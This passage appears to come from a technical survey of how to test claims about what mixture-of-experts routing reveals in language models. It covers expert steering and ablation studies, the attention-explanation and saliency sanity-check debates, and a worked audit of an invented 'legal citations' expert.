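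For each concept, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found the expert in each layer that scored highest on a few words expressing the concept. While Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a continuation, they added a constant of 8 to these experts' scores in 16 middle layers at once, so the intervention promoted a chain of experts rather than a single one. As a control, they promoted random experts by the same amount.

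The researchers chose the religion experts using Chinese words and measured the effect on English ones, so that the result would not merely reflect the words used to select the experts. Promoting these experts on neutral English prompts made religious words about seven times as probable as promoting random experts did, but the probability was still only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Changing experts had a much more visible effect on format. When the researchers sent a colon in computer code to the experts that normally handle colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote.

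Promoting the law experts had only a weak effect on the words that Athmaram and colleagues had listed for law, and no effect on a second list they had held back. It raised religious words about as much as legal ones. Of the nine concepts tested, only religion and money showed strong effects that were specific to the concept.

The experiments also separate an expert's identity from its weight. Adding 8 to a score pushes the expert's gate weight to about 0.96, while a top-scoring expert normally has about 0.42. Athmaram and colleagues therefore tried smaller weights. At a nominal 0.42, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 9.8. Random experts with the same weight had no such effect. At a nominal 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared. (Rescaling raised the actual weights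 to 0.55 and 0.27.)

The choice of expert therefore determines the direction of the change, and the gate weight determines its size. This is the best support in a full-sized model for treating a high gate weight as meaningful. But it shows that a chain of experts can push the model towards religious words, not that the model needs those experts to write about religion. In the toy layer, forcing D to run might make some word more likely even if the router never selects D when that word comes next. Testing whether the model needs the experts requires removing them on text where they normally run.

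### Small models with simple experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, carried out both kinds of test, in models small and simple enough for clean results. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert has rank 1, meaning that it reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction to the residual stream:

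$$E_i(x) = \text{SiLU}(r_i \cdot x) \, v_i$$

The expert's output is always a multiple of $v_i$, and the input determines only its size and sign. A researcher can therefore learn what the expert outputs by checking which words $v_i$ promotes.

Removing a single expert sometimes had a large effect. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model gave "brain" a probability of 15.6%. Zeroing one expert in the seventh layer reduced this to 3.9%. Blocking an expert whose vector promotes words about time lowered the total probability of such words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking one for place names lowered the total probability of place names by 23%. Blocking two other labelled experts, one for numbers and one for connecting words such as "moreover", had almost no effect because they rarely ran on the test prompts.

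Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts as a control, and this changed nothing. But a random expert among 1,024 will almost never be running at a given token, and blocking an idle expert can't change the output. Blocking another expert that was running would be a better comparison.

Replacing an expert's output vector gives more specific evidence. Doing this to the place-name expert reduced the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts. The router, the other experts and the gate weights at that layer stayed the same, so the change must come from this expert's output.

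Steering towards the time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Steering towards an expert associated with "court" and "case" raised the probability of legal words by 19%. When experts in different layers were steered together, the combined effect was nearly the sum of their separate effects. Steering towards two experts in the same layer considerably weakened the stronger effect, because changing the routing for one expert also changed it for the others.

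Even rank-1 experts are mostly hard to label, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call them "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning. When they inspected the words each expert promotes, they classed only about 15% of the experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately mixed. A single output direction can promote several unrelated groups of words. These results can't simply carry over to an OLMoE expert, which has 1,024 neurons and therefore 1,024 such directions.

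These models also have an unusual router, which gives each expert a reference point in a 64-dimensional space and selects experts by the cosine similarity between that point and a projection of the hidden state. Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the tests with an ordinary linear router and found that they could steer it to a comparable degree. But they compared time words in one model with place names in the other, so the figures don't show which router responds more strongly. They think the advantage of cosine routing is that it is easier to inspect, because the reference points show which experts are alike. With a linear router, they had to run prompts to find the relevant experts.

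A router that is easier to read doesn't appear to produce more specialised experts. For a matched comparison in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained linear and cosine routers with 256 experts per layer and three random seeds each. The linear router reached a perplexity of 12.45 and the cosine router 12.57, and they scored about the same on two measures of how coherent and distinct the experts' tokens were. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the degree of specialisation mainly to the training recipe, including its load balancing.

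## Checks that a routing-based explanation should pass

Inferring what an expert does from its router probabilities resembles two earlier shortcuts. Many researchers used attention weights to explain a text classifier's decisions, and heat maps over an image to explain an image classifier's. Most of the tests that other researchers then applied to these practices also work on routers.

### Attention weights

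The text classifiers in this dispute use a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. Attention gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$ through a softmax, and the classifier decides from the weighted sum

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

An MoE layer computes the same kind of sum, with experts in place of words and gate weights in place of attention weights.

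Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's decision, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different decision. Neither expectation held consistently. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. For recurrent networks, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. For simpler networks that process each word separately, it averaged between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that recurrent networks do worse because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, while its weight is attributed to a single word.

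They also searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the classifier gave the same output. They found such substitutes for many texts. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, perhaps because a few informative words determine the output for those records.

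Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a decision depends on what an explanation has to do. Substitute weights show that attention is not the only possible explanation, but it may still be one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace chose the substitutes separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes attention, so no trained model had produced them. Finding substitutes also proves little when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to a single number, because many different sets of weights can produce the same number.

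"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests of whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions. One test trained classifiers with equal weights on every word. The F1 score on news topics hardly changed (0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights), while on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The news data therefore couldn't settle whether attention explains predictions, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test trained eight models from different random seeds. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between seeds that finding substitute weights that gave similar predictions looked less remarkable.

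An unselected expert adds nothing to its layer's output, whereas even a word with an attention weight of 0.01 adds something to the attention sum. In OLMoE, the routing record therefore establishes that 56 of a layer's 64 experts contributed nothing at a given token. Jain and Wallace suggest that this kind of hard selection may be more transparent, because the selected inputs are "by construction responsible" for the output. But the eight selected experts share that responsibility, and the routing record doesn't show how responsible each one is.

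Substitute weights are also harder to find within one MoE layer. If the eight experts' outputs are linearly independent, no other gate weights for those experts give the same layer output. Different weights can still lead to the same prediction, because later layers can turn different outputs into the same prediction. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, many substitute sets of experts still gave the next token a high probability when the model was confident. The objection about bypassing the trained component applies to these experiments too, because the router hadn't chosen those sets.

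As in recurrent networks, the hidden state that reaches a router already contains information from earlier tokens, so an expert that runs on the word "section" may be responding to the statute named before it. A researcher can also use the equal-weights baseline, which keeps the selected experts but gives them equal gate weights with the same total, and measure whether predictions get worse. If they don't, the differences between the original gate weights can't explain much.

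### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to its classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made such maps for trained networks, replaced the networks' weights with random ones from the output layer downwards, and made the maps again. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

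A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. A method whose maps stay the same when the labels are shuffled can't explain anything about how images relate to their labels. Some maps still looked plausible even though their values had changed a great deal, so visual inspection was a poor guide.

Routing charts carry a similar risk. Any linear router, even one with random rows, gives similar scores to similar hidden states. A random router would therefore probably also spread legal text unevenly over its experts, and the unevenness would come from the hidden states, much as the edges come from the image. To measure this, a researcher can save the hidden states, replace the router's rows with random ones of the same lengths, and count how many experts would still get a subject label.

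Failing the random-weights test would mean less for a router than for a saliency map. The routing chart would still correctly show which experts ran in the real model, but it wouldn't be evidence that training had given an expert its subject. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's outcome also depends on the images. On specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. Similarly, legal text may be so distinctive that even a random router separates it, so the test is more informative for subjects that are harder to tell apart.

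Engmann and colleagues see using routing statistics for pruning as another case of the same mistake. In all three cases, researchers observed a quantity in a running model and assumed it would predict the effect of an intervention.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a legal expert, the levels look like this:

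- **Association:** the expert runs more often on legal text than on other text.
- **Intervention:** silencing the expert raises the average loss on legal text.
- **Counterfactual:** without the expert, the model would have got the section number in this particular sentence wrong.

Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next. A written label that predicts when an expert runs is associational evidence, however high its score. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatically written labels scored well even on random structure, so the labelling procedure needs a baseline. One option is to measure the score it gets on randomly chosen tokens, treated as if they had all been routed to one expert.

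A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about one expert at one token by running the same prompt again with the expert's output set to zero. The view that most counterfactual claims are impossible to verify without further controls therefore seems too pessimistic for this case. The result applies only to that prompt, and it depends on what is held fixed, such as the other gate weights and the experts that later layers select.

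An intervention can also show that something is sufficient without showing that it is necessary, as when Athmaram and colleagues promoted the religion experts. Calling an expert "the" legal expert implies that no other expert does the same job, which requires a separate test.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could imply more than their evidence supported. Their pilot study classified claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so it measures wording more than error. Still, careful wording takes little effort, and an author who writes that an expert "runs on" certain tokens claims much less than one who writes that it "is needed for" them.

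### The checks

The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most effort. "Logs" means a record of each token, its position, the experts selected for it and their router probabilities. "Weights" means access to the model itself.

| Check | Procedure | Premise tested | Result that refutes the explanation | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Compare how often the expert runs on text that fits the label with how often it runs on all text, and with the rates after shuffling the labels | 1: the probability follows content | Shuffled labels often produce an equally high rate | Logs |
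| Matched word and position | Compare the same words, at similar positions, inside and outside text that fits the label | 1: the probability follows content | The difference disappears | Logs |
| Held-out prediction | Use the label alone to predict where the expert runs on new text, and count false alarms and misses | 2: the content is one describable thing | The label does no better than a list of frequent tokens | Logs |
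| Contribution | Rank tokens by gate weight times output length, and add up the contributions | 3: a high probability means a large contribution | Most of the total falls on tokens that don't fit the label | Weights |
| Ablation | Silence the expert on tokens that fit the label and on tokens that don't, and do the same to another running expert of equal gate weight | 4: the output depends on the contribution | The loss rises no more than for the other expert, or the excess is the same on both kinds of token | Weights |
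| Repetition | Repeat the checks on generated text, other checkpoints and other training seeds | How far all four extend | The explanation holds only for the original text or model | Logs for routing, weights for the rest |

**Baselines.** An expert usually gets a label because it stood out among many. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so a one-in-a-thousand result for any single expert should occur about once in the model by chance. After each shuffle, the researcher should therefore record the highest rate that any expert reaches, not only the labelled expert's rate. The shuffle should also move labels between whole passages, as Hou and Yurtsever do with domains, because tokens in the same contract have much in common.

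An expert that rarely runs can look specialised by chance because it receives few tokens. To account for this, Herbst and colleagues simulate an expert that receives the same number of tokens, drawn at random from all the tokens that pass through the layer.

**Matched word and position.** For expert $i$, the matched difference is

$$D_i = \sum_v q_v \left[ P(i \mid v, \text{fits}) - P(i \mid v, \text{other}) \right]$$

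where $q_v$ is word $v$'s share of the tokens that fit the label, and each probability is the fraction of that word's occurrences on which the expert runs. To control for position as well, the researcher compares only occurrences in the same part of a document. Words that appear only in legal text have to stay out of the sum. As Joshi and colleagues point out about sentiment and topic, data can't separate two properties that always change together. If "hereinafter" never occurs outside contracts, no log can show whether the expert responds to the word or to the contract.

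**Held-out prediction.** Some tokens fit an expert's label but don't activate the expert (false alarms), and others activate it but don't fit the label (misses). Domain charts show only false alarms. To find the misses, a researcher has to read a random sample of all the tokens the expert receives. The lookup table that Lasy and colleagues used for comparison is a sensible minimum standard for a label.

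**Contribution.** The sum of contributions should leave out attention sinks. It is also useful to check whether the top examples by probability and the top examples by contribution suggest the same label.

**Ablation.** The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

$$\delta = \left( \Delta L_i - \Delta L_c \right)_{\text{fits}} - \left( \Delta L_i - \Delta L_c \right)_{\text{other}}$$

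Here $\Delta L_i$ is the average rise in loss from silencing the labelled expert, and $\Delta L_c$ is the rise from silencing the comparison expert $c$ at the same tokens. Subtracting $\Delta L_c$ corrects for tokens where silencing any expert would raise the loss. Subtracting the result on other tokens corrects for an expert that matters more than its weight suggests on every kind of text. The researcher should leave the other gate weights unchanged, as Engmann and colleagues did.

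The sample has to be large enough to detect the effect in question. With 200 tokens per layer, the 95% intervals in the audit by Engmann and colleagues extended about 0.14 on either side of each effect size. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 800 tokens. A result near zero in an early layer is also ambiguous, because silencing almost any single expert there does little harm. It would count against the claim that this expert is necessary, but not against the claim that a group of experts including this one handles legal text, which would have to be tested by silencing the group.

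**Repetition.** Expert numbers stay the same across checkpoints from one training run, so a researcher can follow an expert through training. The numbers don't correspond between models trained from different seeds, so the researcher has to test whether any expert in the second model passes the same checks. If none does, the label may still be true of the first model, but it isn't a general consequence of the architecture and training data.

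### An audit of an imagined expert

In this invented example, a model has 64 experts per layer and runs eight for each token. A researcher notices that expert 17 in a middle layer often has a high router probability on citations such as "410 U.S. 113", and proposes that this expert handles legal citations.

The test text has a million tokens, of which 20,000 belong to legal citations. Expert 17 runs on 14,000 of the citation tokens, or 70%, while it runs on 12.5% of all tokens. In a thousand shuffles of the labels between documents, no expert in the model runs on more than 35% of the tokens labeled as citations, so the explanation passes both baseline checks.

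Citations consist largely of numbers, full stops and abbreviations, so the researcher next compares these tokens with the same tokens elsewhere.

| Tokens | Share of citation tokens | Expert runs, in legal citations | Expert runs, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| Full stops | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| Abbreviations and "v" | 20% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted average | | 70% | 36% |

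The matched difference is 34 percentage points, about three-fifths of the original 57.5. Matching for position as well changes little. The explanation passes again, although the router would select the expert for the abbreviations almost as often without a citation around them.

The label "legal citations" then fails on held-out text. On another million tokens with the same rates, it produces 6,000 false alarms and 111,000 misses. Its precision is 0.70 but its recall is only 0.11, so its F1 is 0.19, which is lower than the 0.22 from predicting that the expert runs on every token.

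A random sample of the misses includes many tokens from bibliographies, footnotes and references to Bible verses. The researcher changes the label to "references to numbered or dated sources" and tests it on a third text, because the second one suggested the new label. In the third text, 80,000 tokens fit the label, and the expert runs on 52,000 of them. Precision is 0.65, recall is 0.42 and F1 is 0.51, compared with an F1 of 0.33 for a lookup table of frequent tokens. When the same words are compared, the expert runs on 70% of tokens in legal citations and 66% in other references. Shuffling the "legal" and "other" labels between documents often produces a gap that large, so the routing data don't support including "legal" in the label.

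The new label still doesn't cover 73,000 of the expert's 125,000 tokens. But the expert's contributions on those tokens have an average length of 0.3, compared with 1.5 on references. References therefore account for 78,000 of the 99,900 total length of the expert's contributions, or 78%. Legal citations alone account for 21%. The contribution check supports the wider label and refutes the original one.

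For the ablation, the researcher takes 1,000 tokens of each kind that are routed to expert 17. At each token, the researcher compares expert 17 with the other active expert whose gate weight is closest to expert 17's.

| Tokens | Rise in loss without expert 17 | Rise without the comparison expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Other references | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
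| Everything else | 0.012 | 0.013 | −0.001 |

The excess averages 0.038 on references and −0.001 on other tokens, a difference of 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). Predictions on references therefore depend more on this expert than on others of equal weight. The effect is small, since a rise of 0.06 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6%.

The result is less favourable for generated text. When the model writes 500 citations on request, the expert runs on 68% of their tokens, much as before, but silencing the expert throughout only reduces the number of correctly formatted citations from 485 to 475. That drop could easily be chance, so the researcher has no evidence that the model needs the expert to write a citation.

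In one of two further models trained from other seeds, expert 41 passes the same checks. In the other, the router splits the references among three experts, none of which runs on more than 35% of the reference tokens.

These checks support only the claim that expert 17 in this model tends to run on references to numbered or dated sources, produces most of its output there, and slightly improves the model's predictions of such references in existing text.

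The researcher could have completed the first three checks and the routing part of the repetition with only the routing logs. That would have been enough to drop the word "legal". But the researcher would also have seen that the label misses 58% of the expert's tokens, and might reasonably have abandoned the label. Only the expert's output vectors show that the expert contributes little to those tokens. Logging the length of each selected expert's output as well would be enough for that check, but ablation would still require the model's weights.
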